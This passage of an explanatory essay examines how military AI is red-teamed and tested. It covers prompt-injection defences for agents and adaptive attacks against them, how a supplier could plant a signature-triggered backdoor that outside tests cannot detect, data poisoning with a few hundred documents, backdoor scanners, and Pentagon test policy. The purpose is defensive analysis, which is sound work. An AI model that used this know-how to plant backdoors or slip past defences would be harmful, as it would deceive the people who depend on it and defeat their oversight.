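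The designers of the other defence had claimed only 16% accuracy, against an attacker who could alter the image about half as much, and the re-test found 15%. Their claim held because they had tested the defence with a strong attack and published the poor result. A contractor that reports a lower figure than a competitor may likewise have tested its system better.

The 47% figure is too old to represent the best current result. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), the main drawbacks of adversarial training remain: it is hard to apply to large models, it lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and its protection does not carry over well from one kind of attack to another. The last drawback matters most for the drone, because training it to resist faint changes across the whole picture may do little against a bold pattern on a roof.

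The defences that work best for agents restrict what the agent can do instead of trying to recognise malicious instructions. ROPE, for example, allows a sensitive detail, such as the account for a payment, only if it can trace that detail to the user. An account number from an injected instruction fails this check however the attacker words the instruction. Neither of the attacks that Ma and colleagues used succeeded more than 11% of the time against ROPE or two similar defences, Progent and DRIFT, on any type of task. Such defences work only if somebody has written the right rules, and a rule about payments is much easier to write than one that describes what a lorry looks like.

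Four of ROPE's five designers took part in that study, so it is another test by the defence's own designers. CaMeL provides better evidence because it is the same general kind of defence but was built by other researchers. It was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it also reduced the agent's usefulness the most on four of the five models.

The defences varied widely in how much they reduced the agent's ability to complete ordinary tasks. On Claude Haiku 4.5, DRIFT cut the share of tasks completed from 70.2% to 45.6%. Progent and ROPE lowered it by at most seven percentage points on any of the main models. PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the completion rate by a quarter to a half because they removed harmless text that the agent needed, and they still let many adaptive attacks through. If a test counts only resisted attacks, a defence can improve its score by blocking harmless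 material. Similarly, a drone that marked every patch of road as a vehicle would never miss a painted lorry, but it would be unusable.

He and colleagues propose a defence that trains the agent to check each step against the user's request. The six adaptive attacks succeeded against it 2.92% of the time on one model and 3.75% on the other. With 40 cases for each attack, that is 7 and 9 successes in 240 attempts. This is a better test than most because the attacks came from other researchers and the designers kept them out of the training. But nearly all of the thirteen defences that failed in 2020 had also passed adaptive tests run by their designers, so someone else needs to repeat the result.

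### Why a red team's result is a lower limit

Let A be the set of all attacks within the enemy's means, and let s(a) be the share of attempts in which attack a succeeds. The army wants to know its vulnerability to the best attack in the set:

V = max s(a), over every a in A

A red team can try only some of those attacks. The best one it finds may be as good as the best in the whole set or much worse, so V is at least as high as the red team's figure. Trying more attacks can raise that figure or leave it unchanged, and no number of failed attacks can lower V.

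The measured success rate against DataFilter on GPT-4o-mini varied widely with the attack used. The fixed attack succeeded 12.6% of the time. The best of four earlier adaptive attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time, and the new one succeeded 33.4% of the time with the same number of attempts. A tester who had run only the earlier adaptive attacks could have accurately reported a success rate below 6%, and a reader might have taken that as an upper limit, even though an attacker could succeed about a third of the time or more.

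Even a lower limit requires careful statistics. If a red team tries dozens of roof patterns in the same 40 scenes and reports the best result, some of that pattern's success will be luck. The team should choose its best pattern and then test it in fresh scenes. Suppose the pattern hides the lorry in 12 of 40 fresh scenes. The army can then be 95% confident that it works at least 18% of the time in such conditions, but the result does not rule out the enemy having a better pattern, even one that works every time.

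The limit also applies only to an enemy who could have carried out the red team's attack. If the red team used the model's weights and the enemy has no copy, the enemy's best attack may be weaker. That is a reason for an army to state its threat model with every result, and to revise the result if somebody steals the weights.

Testers sometimes argue that they are close to the true figure because further searching finds almost nothing. Tramèr and colleagues argued this about the separate detectors, after a longer search lowered accuracy by only one more point. The argument is reasonable for the method they used, and the simplicity of the defence supports it. But against the networks trained to differ, one method stopped making progress while the defence still classified 7% of the images correctly, and a different method then reduced that to zero. When a search stops finding failures, it shows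 that an enemy with the same methods and similar resources would probably do no better. That may be enough against amateurs, but a rival state has the resources to try other methods.

Researchers disagree about how much of the work of attacking a defence can be automated. Tramèr and colleagues argue that people must design adaptive attacks by hand for each defence. In their re-tests, the leading automated tool of the time only partly defeated two defences that they broke completely. Ma and colleagues reply that attacks that need human guidance are hard to reproduce or to run on a large scale. An army could use both kinds of attack. It could run an automated attack after every software update to catch new weaknesses with little effort, as long as it did not treat a pass as proof of security. It would also have to keep changing the attack, since contractors will learn to build systems that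 pass a test they know.

Automated attacks should also improve as the AI models that run them improve, as Ma and colleagues expect of their own method. A red team's figure can therefore go out of date even if nobody changes the weapon's software, because later attacks may succeed where earlier ones failed.

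## Backdoors that tests cannot detect

An enemy with access to a weapon's development can plant a flaw instead of searching for one. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour, planted in a system, that appears only when a secret *trigger* is present. The drone's supplier could train the software to find every vehicle except those with one particular pattern on the roof, then sell the pattern to the enemy. A single employee, or an outsider who slips altered pictures into the training data, might also be able to plant such a backdoor.

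Ordinary security software offers little protection against these backdoors. Scanning tools can look for malware in a model's files, but Microsoft distinguishes such malware from a conditional instruction the model has learned, which exists only in its weights. An engineer who opens the file sees millions of numbers, none of which looks suspicious by itself.

### A trigger that only its owner can make

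*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines what a dishonest supplier could hide in a model. In its example, a bank pays a company to train a model that decides on loans. The company secretly knows how to get any application approved by changing a few details, and sells this service to applicants. The bank can check the model's accuracy on held-out applications, but this won't reveal the backdoor because none of them contains the secret changes.

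The simplest trigger would be a password somewhere in the input, but close study of the model might reveal it, and anyone who saw the password in use could copy it. Using a digital signature as the trigger avoids both problems.

A signature scheme has two linked keys. The owner of the private key can calculate a signature for any message. The signature is a string of digits that fits only that message. Anyone with the public key can check whether a signature fits, but the public key does not help anyone make one. Software companies sign their updates this way so that phones can reject forgeries.

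The dishonest supplier adds a signature check to an honest model. The altered model treats one part of each input as a possible signature for the rest. If h(x) is the honest model's answer to an input x, the altered model's answer is

- the supplier's chosen answer, if x contains a valid signature
- h(x), if it does not

The altered model contains only the public key. The supplier keeps the private key and can use it to trigger the backdoor with any input by changing a small part of that input.

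### Why outside tests find nothing

Any input for which the honest and altered models give different answers must contain a valid signature. A tester without the private key could find such an input only by forging a signature. If no efficient method of forgery exists, no efficient tester can find such an input, or tell from the answers which model is being tested.

Random testing is also very unlikely to trigger the backdoor. If a random input had a 1 in 2^128 chance of containing a valid signature, a tester who tried a billion inputs a second for a century would have about a 1 in 10^20 chance of hitting one. The roof pattern that appeared in one ordinary scene in a billion was far easier to find.

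The theorem assumes that unforgeable signature schemes exist. They do if *one-way functions*, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse, exist. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. The theorem covers testers who see only inputs and outputs, and whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length. The inputs must also be long enough to hold a signature. Under these conditions, even seeing many triggered inputs does not help a tester make a new one.

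If a model passes such tests, the army should therefore remain as suspicious as it was before. If it thought there was a 2% chance that the supplier had planted this kind of backdoor, it should still think so after a million clean trials, because an altered model was just as likely to pass them as an unaltered one. Only other evidence, such as what the army learns about the supplier, can change that estimate.

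Using the backdoor in the field may be harder than planting it. One wrong digit invalidates a signature, and dust, shadow or a change of angle would alter many of the digits a camera records from a painted roof. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes, which can recover a damaged message, could make the trigger less fragile. Even so, the method is better suited to systems that receive digital files, such as an assistant that reads captured documents, than to a drone that watches a road.

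### What inspecting the model can reveal

An engineer with the model's weights may notice the signature check, even if they cannot produce an input that triggers it. A separate result in the 2022 paper describes backdoors that testers cannot detect even with the weights and the training data, but it applies to far fewer models.

This backdoor applies to networks with a single hidden layer, whose weights the supplier draws at random and never changes. The supplier follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, giving them a hidden regularity. Adding a secret key to any input then reverses the model's answer. To detect the regularity, a tester would have to solve problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers. Unlike with the signature trigger,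 anyone who has seen one triggered input can use this backdoor on other inputs.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains why the result is hard to extend to the models people use. The proof compares the altered weights with a known random distribution, but a trained model's weights have no known distribution. Another problem is how a planted signal would pass from one layer to the next in models with many layers.

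Newer work has removed part of this limit. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a similar result for a large class of networks with many layers. Their backdoored and honest models are so alike statistically that even a tester with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell them apart. However, this backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that produce almost the same output, whereas the earlier ones let a small change to an input produce a different answer.

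These results also limit what a certificate of robustness can mean. Where the 2022 white-box proof applies, no efficient inspection can certify an honest model as robust to small input changes and refuse the certificate to a backdoored one, because such an inspection would tell the two apart. The army would therefore need to trust how the supplier made the model as well as its finished weights.

"Undetectable" here refers only to tests on the finished model. Investigators might still catch a dishonest supplier through its training records or an employee's confession. The theorems show that clean test results cannot rule out such a backdoor in a fielded weapon, but they are not evidence that anyone has planted one.

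### How few poisoned documents are enough

An attacker who cannot modify a model directly may still be able to alter its training data, which is called *data poisoning*. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. That would make larger models harder to poison, because they train on more text.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The team, mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights each. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

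With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, although the largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. In smaller experiments, the number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the training data. These included one experiment in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German and another in which it made a model comply with harmful requests.

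The study is good evidence that a larger training set does not by itself dilute a backdoor away, but it is weaker evidence about weapons. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the researchers do not know whether subtler sabotage would take more documents. They also did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the realistic later training that turns a raw model into a product. All the models handled text, so the figure of 250 documents may not apply to models trained on photographs of lorries.

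Poisoning also seems unable to plant a trigger as strong as a digital signature. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. The model has to learn the trigger rule from those examples. If it can, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, as a secure signature is, the poisoning fails. In experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

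But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and an enemy saving its backdoor for a war won't supply any. Kaneko's result would help an army recover after the first attack but not find the backdoor beforehand. It also doesn't cover attackers who can tamper with the weights or the random numbers used in training, so a dishonest supplier or insider remains a greater threat than someone who can only poison data.

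### Looking for triggers in finished models

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft developed to find backdoors in language models. Poisoned models tend to memorise some of the poisoned data, so the scanner gets the model to produce memorised text, picks out suspicious phrases and checks whether any of them causes the unusual internal patterns typical of a trigger. It requires no knowledge of the backdoor but does not work on proprietary models (The Hacker News, 2026). To use it, an army would therefore have to insist on receiving the model's weights.

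*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in one test, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models with backdoors that made them write insecure code. This is promising for a method that starts without knowing the trigger, but six models are too few to show how often it fails. Even rare failures matter, because an enemy that can obtain the scanner will choose a backdoor it misses. The scanner works best on fixed trigger phrases and may fail on triggers that depend on context.

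One check of the scanner's starting point gave a poor result. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) planted a backdoor that responded to obsessive writing about Harry Potter, then sampled 512 short outputs from the model. Only one was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. The check covered a single backdoor with an unusually loose trigger, so it is weak evidence of how the scanner performs on fixed phrases.

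*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with about 800 backdoored models of one billion to 70 billion parameters. The defender has the weights and knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean copy for comparison. Methods that calculated likely triggers from the weights never found the planted one. They did find other strings that broke the model's safeguards. A tester could mistake one of these for the backdoor and be falsely reassured.

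A simple search did find the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective. The researchers tried about 24,000 candidates on about 150 prompts each and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. But they had put the real trigger on the list, and the other candidates were a random sample of single *tokens*, the words or pieces of words that a model reads as one unit. Testing that sample on one model takes about 3.6 million runs, and covering the model's whole vocabulary would take more. Longer triggers are much harder to find this way, because even 24,000 tokens can form about 8 × 10^21 five-token phrases, too many to try.

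Testers could also examine a model's internal activity. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) separated triggered from ordinary prompts almost perfectly in models of one billion and eight billion parameters. However, they studied fixed triggers they already knew, and the internal features that revealed a trigger did not necessarily control the model's response to it. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) raises the possibility that a backdoor from the first stage of training works through the same parts of the model as normal behaviour, in which case a monitor that looks for unusual activity could miss it.

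### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, and compares this to washing hands without checking for germs first.

Their simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers, wrapping round at a fixed total as a clock does. It gets 15% of calculations wrong, scattered at random, including 2 + 2. To avoid asking for 2 + 2 directly, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute 2 + u and 2 − u, and then has it add the two results. The u cancels, so the answer should be 4. All three steps will be right about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, the chance of error soon becomes tiny, but the user still doesn't learn whether anyone tampered with the program.

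The method needs a model that is accurate on average, which ordinary tests can establish, and a task with a simple, known mathematical structure. It also has to take less work than training a new model, or the defender might as well train one. The 2024 paper proves that such methods work for several kinds of task, including those where the correct answer is close to a weighted sum of the inputs. For these tasks, the number of questions does not grow with the number of inputs, although the effect of small errors in the model can grow.

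Finding a lorry in a picture has no such known structure, so there is no obvious way to replace one picture with several random ones and combine the answers. The method might protect a simple numerical part of a weapon, but at present it cannot protect the drone's recognition software.

A cruder approach adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages the model's answers. The 2022 paper proves that this makes the model give similar answers to similar inputs, so a faint trigger has little effect. But the defender must know roughly how large the trigger might be, and more noise makes the model less accurate. The 2024 paper adds that a supplier can defeat the method by corrupting the model's answers to every input near its target, so that the average is wrong too. A bold roof pattern is also too large a change for modest noise to hide.

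Other methods alter the model itself. Locphylax (Lin, 2026) plants known triggers so that the model's internal representations of backdoors cluster, then trains the model to respond normally. It cut the average success rate of backdoor attacks to 4.41% and kept accuracy on ordinary inputs within 0.5% of the original. However, one backdoor could still work most of the time despite the low average. Locphylax also gives no guarantee against a supplier who knows about it and designs a backdoor to survive it.

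### Retraining and control of the supply chain

Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training their language-switching models on clean text, the trigger gradually became less reliable. How quickly this happened depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Further training costs much less than training a new model, but the army cannot measure how much the backdoor has weakened without knowing the trigger.

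Retraining a model does not remove a signature check. Training changes the weights that affect the model's answers to the training examples, and the check does not affect those answers because none of the examples contains a valid signature. The 2022 paper also shows that a supplier can rebuild any network so that standard training does not change it at all, though an army that tried to retrain such a model would notice that it had not changed.

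Training a new model from random weights removes any backdoor in the supplier's weights. The army then has to pay for the computing and find people who can do the training, which may be what it hired the supplier for. If it uses the same poisoned data, it may also train the backdoor into the new model.

A supplier could instead provide a mathematical proof that it had run an agreed training program on agreed data. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself. The army would also have to supply the random numbers or verify where they came from, since tampering with them is enough to plant a backdoor in some models. The proof works only if both sides can specify the training in advance, so it is better suited to a supplier that rents out computers than to one hired for its expertise.

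Checking training data is difficult at the scale of a language model. If ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones in the 2025 study, the 13-billion-parameter model would have learned from about 155 million documents. Inspectors would have to read about 1.9 million of them, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of 250 poisoned documents. They would still need to recognise the poison. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, so choosing well-known sources is not enough.

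A military data set can be much smaller. If the drone's software was trained on 100,000 photographs and 250 were poisoned, inspectors would need to look at only about 1,200 for the same chance of seeing a poisoned one. The army could also record who took and labelled each picture, which would help it trace the other poisoned pictures once it had found one. Neither measure would stop a supplier or an insider from changing the model after training.

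The army could protect itself against such a person by buying a second model from a separate supplier and investigating whenever the two disagreed. Models trained independently may share natural blind spots, as the Go programs did, but a second supplier's model is very unlikely to respond to the first supplier's secret key. The army would have to pay for two models and investigate many disagreements with innocent causes. The suppliers would also need separate staff and training data, because a poisoned data set could plant the same backdoor in both models.

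## Threat-representative testing of American weapons and military AI

No test of a finished model can rule out a well-made backdoor, so a military has to choose which dangers its tests will cover. The Pentagon relies mainly on threat-representative testing, which covers the dangers that intelligence agencies have described. Many of the Pentagon's test rules are public, and congressional auditors have published detailed accounts of how testing works in practice.

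### From an intelligence report to a test result

Suppose an enemy has a new jammer that blocks satellite navigation, and the army wants to know whether its drone can still patrol the right road. Intelligence officers first have to learn about the jammer, perhaps by photographing it on a lorry, recording its signal during an exercise or obtaining its manual. From this they describe its power, its range and how crews use it.

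Another office checks the description against the evidence and approves it for use in tests, a step called *validation*. This stops a weapons programme from picking a version of the threat that its weapon can beat. Engineers then build a stand-in, which may be a transmitter that sends the same signal, a target the size of an enemy aircraft or a computer model. Ordinary crews fly the drone against the stand-in, and evaluators report how often the drone did its job and why it sometimes failed.

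A secret roof pattern would have to go through the same steps before a test could include it. Intelligence would first have to find some trace of it. The enemy can calculate the pattern on its own computers and store it as a file, so there may be nothing to photograph or intercept, in which case the army would need an informant like Schmidt. A vague report that the enemy can hide lorries from drones might fail validation because nobody could confirm it. If it passed, engineers would still need the pattern itself to build a stand-in, since a slightly different one may not work. Testers would have to try it at a height and in a light where it works. Evaluators would then have to identify the pattern as the cause of any missed lorries, and they might blame glare if the drone missed only one or two.

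The chance that a test based on the threat description catches the pattern cannot be higher than the chance that intelligence learns about it. If intelligence has a 2% chance of learning about it, better stand-ins and longer trials cannot raise the chance of catching it this way above 2%. Testers might also find the pattern by themselves, but that depends on how they search, not on the threat description.

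### Imitating a known attacker

Adversary emulation usually begins with a discovered break-in. Investigators work out what the intruders did at each stage and record it. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes a catalogue of intruders' methods called ATT&CK. A test team chooses a likely adversary, lists its recorded methods and agrees with the system's owner on what the team may touch. The team then carries out the methods in sequence while the system's usual operators work. Evaluators record which methods the defences blocked, when the operators noticed the attack and how long they took to restore the system.

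An exploit normally enters these records only after an adversary has used it and a victim has noticed. Since an adversary has reason to save its best exploits for a war, the records consist mostly of methods it was willing to risk losing.

Emulation can still help against a break-in that begins with a secret exploit. After getting in, an intruder usually has to move to other computers, gain more control and send data out, and may use familiar methods for this. Operators who detect those methods may stop the attack without learning how it began. They have no such second chance with the painted roof, because that attack has succeeded as soon as the drone misses the lorry.

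### What these tests can establish

If a drone keeps to its road in all 60 test flights against a stand-in for an enemy jammer, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 5% on its failure rate, at 95% confidence. The flights don't show how the drone would perform if the enemy doubled the jammer's power, but the army can foresee that change and test for it.

An army can learn something from tests of detection and recovery even about attacks it has never seen. A crew doesn't need to know about the roof pattern to notice that a busy road looks empty, so testers can imitate the pattern's effect without having the pattern. They could make the drone's software drop every vehicle on one stretch of road, without warning the crew, and time how long the crew takes to notice. If 30 crews all noticed within five minutes, the army could be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of similar crews would take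 longer to notice a failure of that kind. A clever enemy would try to cause less obvious failures, such as making the software miss one lorry in heavy traffic, so the trials should include those too.

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees the testing of American weapons, has asked for simulators that reproduce the effects of cyber attacks demonstrated in other tests. DOT&E's request appears in *Test and Evaluation Resources*, which lists shortages in fiscal 2024. Evaluators cannot tell whether the whole system would still work unless a unit carries out its mission under those effects.

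### Simple tools against real weapons

The most detailed public account of such tests is *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress. The report draws on records of cyber tests on weapons from 2012 to 2017 and interviews with officials from nine weapons programmes. Nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing in those years had flaws serious enough to threaten a mission.

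In one test, a two-person team gained access to a weapon system in an hour and full control in a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals and could watch their screens as they worked. A third displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. One team downloaded 100 gigabytes of data.

The methods were mostly basic. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several teams found passwords for commercial software on the internet because nobody had changed the defaults. In some cases, a simple scan shut down parts of the system. Some programmes did better, including one whose system kept out remote attackers but not people with physical access.

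Operators often failed to notice attacks. One test team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it deliberately made its activity obvious. One system's intrusion alarm detected the testers, but its warning light was always red and the operators had learned to ignore it. When a team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because the system often crashed anyway. If operators missed an attack, the testers told them about it to test their response. Some still could not stop the intruders, and in one case the operators needed outside help to restore the system.

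These are the study's most troubling results for an army worried about secret exploits, because operators who miss a noisy intruder using familiar methods have little chance of noticing a quiet one using a new method.

Programmes also did not always fix the flaws that testers found. One had corrected only 1 of the 20 flaws from an earlier assessment, and the next test team used the same flaws to take control. Officials said they had identified a solution but that it had not been applied because of a contractor's error.

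The testers also worked under limits that an enemy would not face. Most tests lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with its system. Pentagon officials told GAO that a determined adversary could spend months or years. Suppose the 41-hour team had ten people, and that one flaw takes 10,000 hours of skilled work to find on average. The discovery formula from Anderson's model gives the team a 4% chance of finding it, and gives ten enemy engineers who each work 2,000 hours a year an 86% chance of finding it within a year.

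With so little time, testers looked for the easiest way in and did not try to find every flaw. They usually imitated attackers of low or moderate skill. The tests generally left out industrial control systems, and none that GAO reviewed covered counterfeit parts. One team could not attack the contractor's network, although the weapon system used it, and another could not attack through classified networks.

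GAO judged from the gaps in the tests that the Pentagon probably knew of only a fraction of the flaws, but it did not estimate the fraction. Its judgement is hard to dispute because DOT&E had noticed that longer tests generally found more flaws than shorter ones, so the shorter tests could not have been finding nearly everything.

Some programme officials thought the results were unrealistic because testers had more information and access than an enemy would. Testers and National Security Agency officials replied that an enemy has more time and money, and that the extra access helps testers imitate a capable one. Their reply is persuasive where the enemy is a state, which may well have stolen the design. Inside information also does little to explain results such as the password guessed in nine seconds. Other officials were confident in untested systems, and cited the security controls they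 had installed as evidence.

The study is less informative about weapons in service. The systems were still in development, so engineers may have corrected some of the flaws before troops received them. The Pentagon had also begun to tighten its rules in 2014, too late to affect most of the designs. The tests covered ordinary software and networks, and a weapon with a learned model can have all of those flaws as well as flaws in the model itself.

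### Threats that testers cannot reproduce

In fiscal 2024, DOT&E reported that testers were struggling to represent even the threats intelligence agencies had described. Recent electronic-warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models that those agencies had approved. The Navy tested its torpedoes against American countermeasures, which work differently from foreign ones. The target missile the Navy used to represent supersonic anti-ship missiles could not copy their evasive manoeuvres.

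Other stand-ins copied only part of the threat. Most of the radar imitators on American ranges could transmit an enemy radar's signal but lacked the processing that helps a modern radar resist jamming. An American jammer might therefore beat the imitator and fail against the real radar. Adversaries were also developing threats faster than engineers could build detailed models of them, so a stand-in could be out of date before testers used it. DOT&E had a reason to stress the shortages because it was arguing for more investment, but its examples are specific enough to take seriously.

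No American range had enough jammers to stand in for those a major power would use against radar, data links or GPS. Testers also found it hard to jam GPS frequently and on several ranges at once, partly because of civil aviation rules.

### Excalibur in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows how much GPS jamming can reduce a weapon's accuracy. Excalibur is an American artillery shell that uses GPS to steer towards its target. In March 2024, Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told a congressional committee that about 70% of the shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, but only 6% did six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming. In May 2024, the Washington Post reported that confidential Ukrainian assessments also showed the hit rate falling below 10%, but over months.

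At a 70% hit rate, three shells have a 97% chance of at least one hit. At 6%, a gun crew would need 49 shells for a 95% chance. Even 49 may be too few, because the calculation assumes that each shell succeeds or fails independently, and a jammer near the target interferes with every shell that approaches it.

Engineers had known about GPS jamming for decades, and Excalibur has motion sensors to help it when it loses the signal. The public figures do not include what the American tests had predicted under jamming, so the fall may not have surprised the testers. But an army that knew only that its enemy had jammers could not have predicted the 6%. The result depended on how Russian crews used their equipment, and they changed their methods after seeing the shells in action. A test against a fixed stand-in cannot reproduce that kind of response.

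### What the rules require for AI

On paper, the Pentagon's standard for autonomous weapons covers such an enemy. Directive 3000.09 requires the weapons to work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A secret roof pattern would count as a countermeasure, but the directive leaves testers to judge what is realistic, and therefore whether they must look for one.

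The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (Manual 5000.101) gives more detailed instructions. It took effect in December 2024 and requires attacks on AI systems as part of live-fire testing. Live-fire tests originally involved shooting at vehicles to find out whether they would protect their crews, but they now also cover attacks on software.

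The manual names four kinds of attack: data poisoning, evasion, interrogation and extraction. Evasion means deceiving the system, which would include the painted roof. Interrogation means questioning a system to learn about it. Extraction usually means copying a model or its training data by sending the model queries, but the manual's glossary defines it as using AI techniques to retrieve information from data. That describes ordinary data analysis, so a programme could meet the definition without finding out whether an enemy can copy its model.

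Several other provisions address problems that appeared in earlier cases. Testers must withhold one set of test data from the developers so that they cannot tune the model to pass. Testers must also help shape contracts that give them the model's weights. Without such terms, a contractor could leave the army with less access to the model than someone who had stolen it. Each programme needs a plan for monitoring the system in service and deciding when changes require new tests. Evaluators must judge whether users can recognise and respond to unexpected behaviour, which many operators in the 2018 study could not do.

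The manual has no matching rule for withholding attacks from developers, and it gives no guidance on how long testers should search for new ones. A team could therefore claim to have tested for evasion after trying a handful of published roof patterns, even though a rival state might spend a year calculating patterns to fool the same model.

The manual also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error as KataGo did, or generative AI, which would include an assistant that summarises captured documents. The Pentagon intends to add them when test procedures mature. The manual covers the surveillance drone because its software learned from labelled pictures, but it would not cover an autonomous fighter that learned tactics by playing against itself. The Go results suggest that such a system may be especially vulnerable to a targeted search. Directive 3000.09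 would still apply if the fighter were an autonomous weapon, but testers would have less guidance on how to meet it.

The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (Manual 5000.103), which took effect in February 2026, governs cyber tests during development. It covers every kind of system and requires people independent of the developers to test a system before each decision to authorise its use. The testers use representative enemy methods, drawing on current intelligence and earlier test results, and measure whether the system can prevent an attack, detect it, identify its cause and recover.

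The manual tells attackers and defenders to collaborate because test time is short. This is a sensible way to find more flaws in a few days, since the attackers can skip obstacles that would only delay them. But testing a crew that knows an attack is coming reveals little about whether it would notice one in a war. Under the manual, later operational tests must still take place, and those are the better time to surprise a crew.

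### DARPA's AI red team

Following these rules requires testers who know how to attack a learned model. In fiscal 2024, DOT&E reported that cyber test teams did not have enough expertise in AI-based attack and defence. DARPA's SABER programme aims to develop those skills by building a red team for battlefield AI.

SABER's red team plans to attack an autonomous ground vehicle and a drone in realistic exercises. It can combine attacks on the model with physical, cyber and electronic methods, as an enemy would. Its level of access to the target varies between trials.

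Comparing those trials would give an army a rough idea of how much it matters to protect the model's weights from theft. For example, the team might hide a lorry from the drone in 10% of attempts with access only to the model's inputs and outputs, and in 60% with access to its weights. Both figures would be lower limits on an adversary's success rate.

DARPA's description of the programme sets out plans and gives no results. DARPA also stated that nobody had practically demonstrated AI-specific attacks in operational settings, so a sceptic could reasonably conclude that the Pentagon should first spend its money on protecting against password problems and jamming, which have already caused trouble in real systems. But an enemy saving an AI-specific attack for a war would keep it hidden, so the lack of a demonstration does not show that no such attack exists.

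### Fewer people to oversee the tests

In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered cuts to DOT&E. The armed services have their own test teams, but DOT&E sets policy, approves test plans for the programmes on its oversight list and reports to Congress. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the order reduced the office from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and ended contractor support within a week. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports a loss of nearly 100 posts.

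The number of people at work fell by less than that. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) counts 82 civilian staff before the order. Some posts have since been restored. The table is based on GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), whose breakdown by area adds up to 89 posts before the cut.

| Area of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
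|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The cyber assessment programme has nearly recovered, while land warfare still has only about a quarter of its former posts. Remaining staff told GAO they had more programmes to oversee, some in fields they did not know well. They mentioned electronic warfare in particular, the field in which Excalibur had failed. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

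The number of programmes on the oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, having been between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. The staff cuts do not account for the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing, others had merged or ended, and DOT&E decided that it no longer needed to oversee some of the rest. Even with the shorter list, there are now nearly four programmes for each civilian post, up from two or three.

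Once a programme that uses AI leaves the list, it no longer needs the head of DOT&E to approve any departure from the procedures in Manual 5000.101. Many new weapons never join the list, because they go through a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026 the list included only 15 of about 110 such efforts, and staff feared that the services could use the route to avoid tests that the law requires.

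Hegseth wrote in his memo that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He estimated the savings at $300 million a year. In November 2025 he explained the wider policy: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He was arguing that waiting for a weapon endangers troops more than receiving one with undiscovered faults.

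The argument for speed has some merit. Excalibur lost most of its accuracy in weeks or months, so even a perfect test report may be out of date if it arrives two years late. Frequent new versions can also break exploits that an enemy has saved, but speed helps an army only if somebody checks those versions and fixes what goes wrong. GAO concluded that the cuts increase the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. Military Times notes that the auditors had not confirmed a case in which this had happened.

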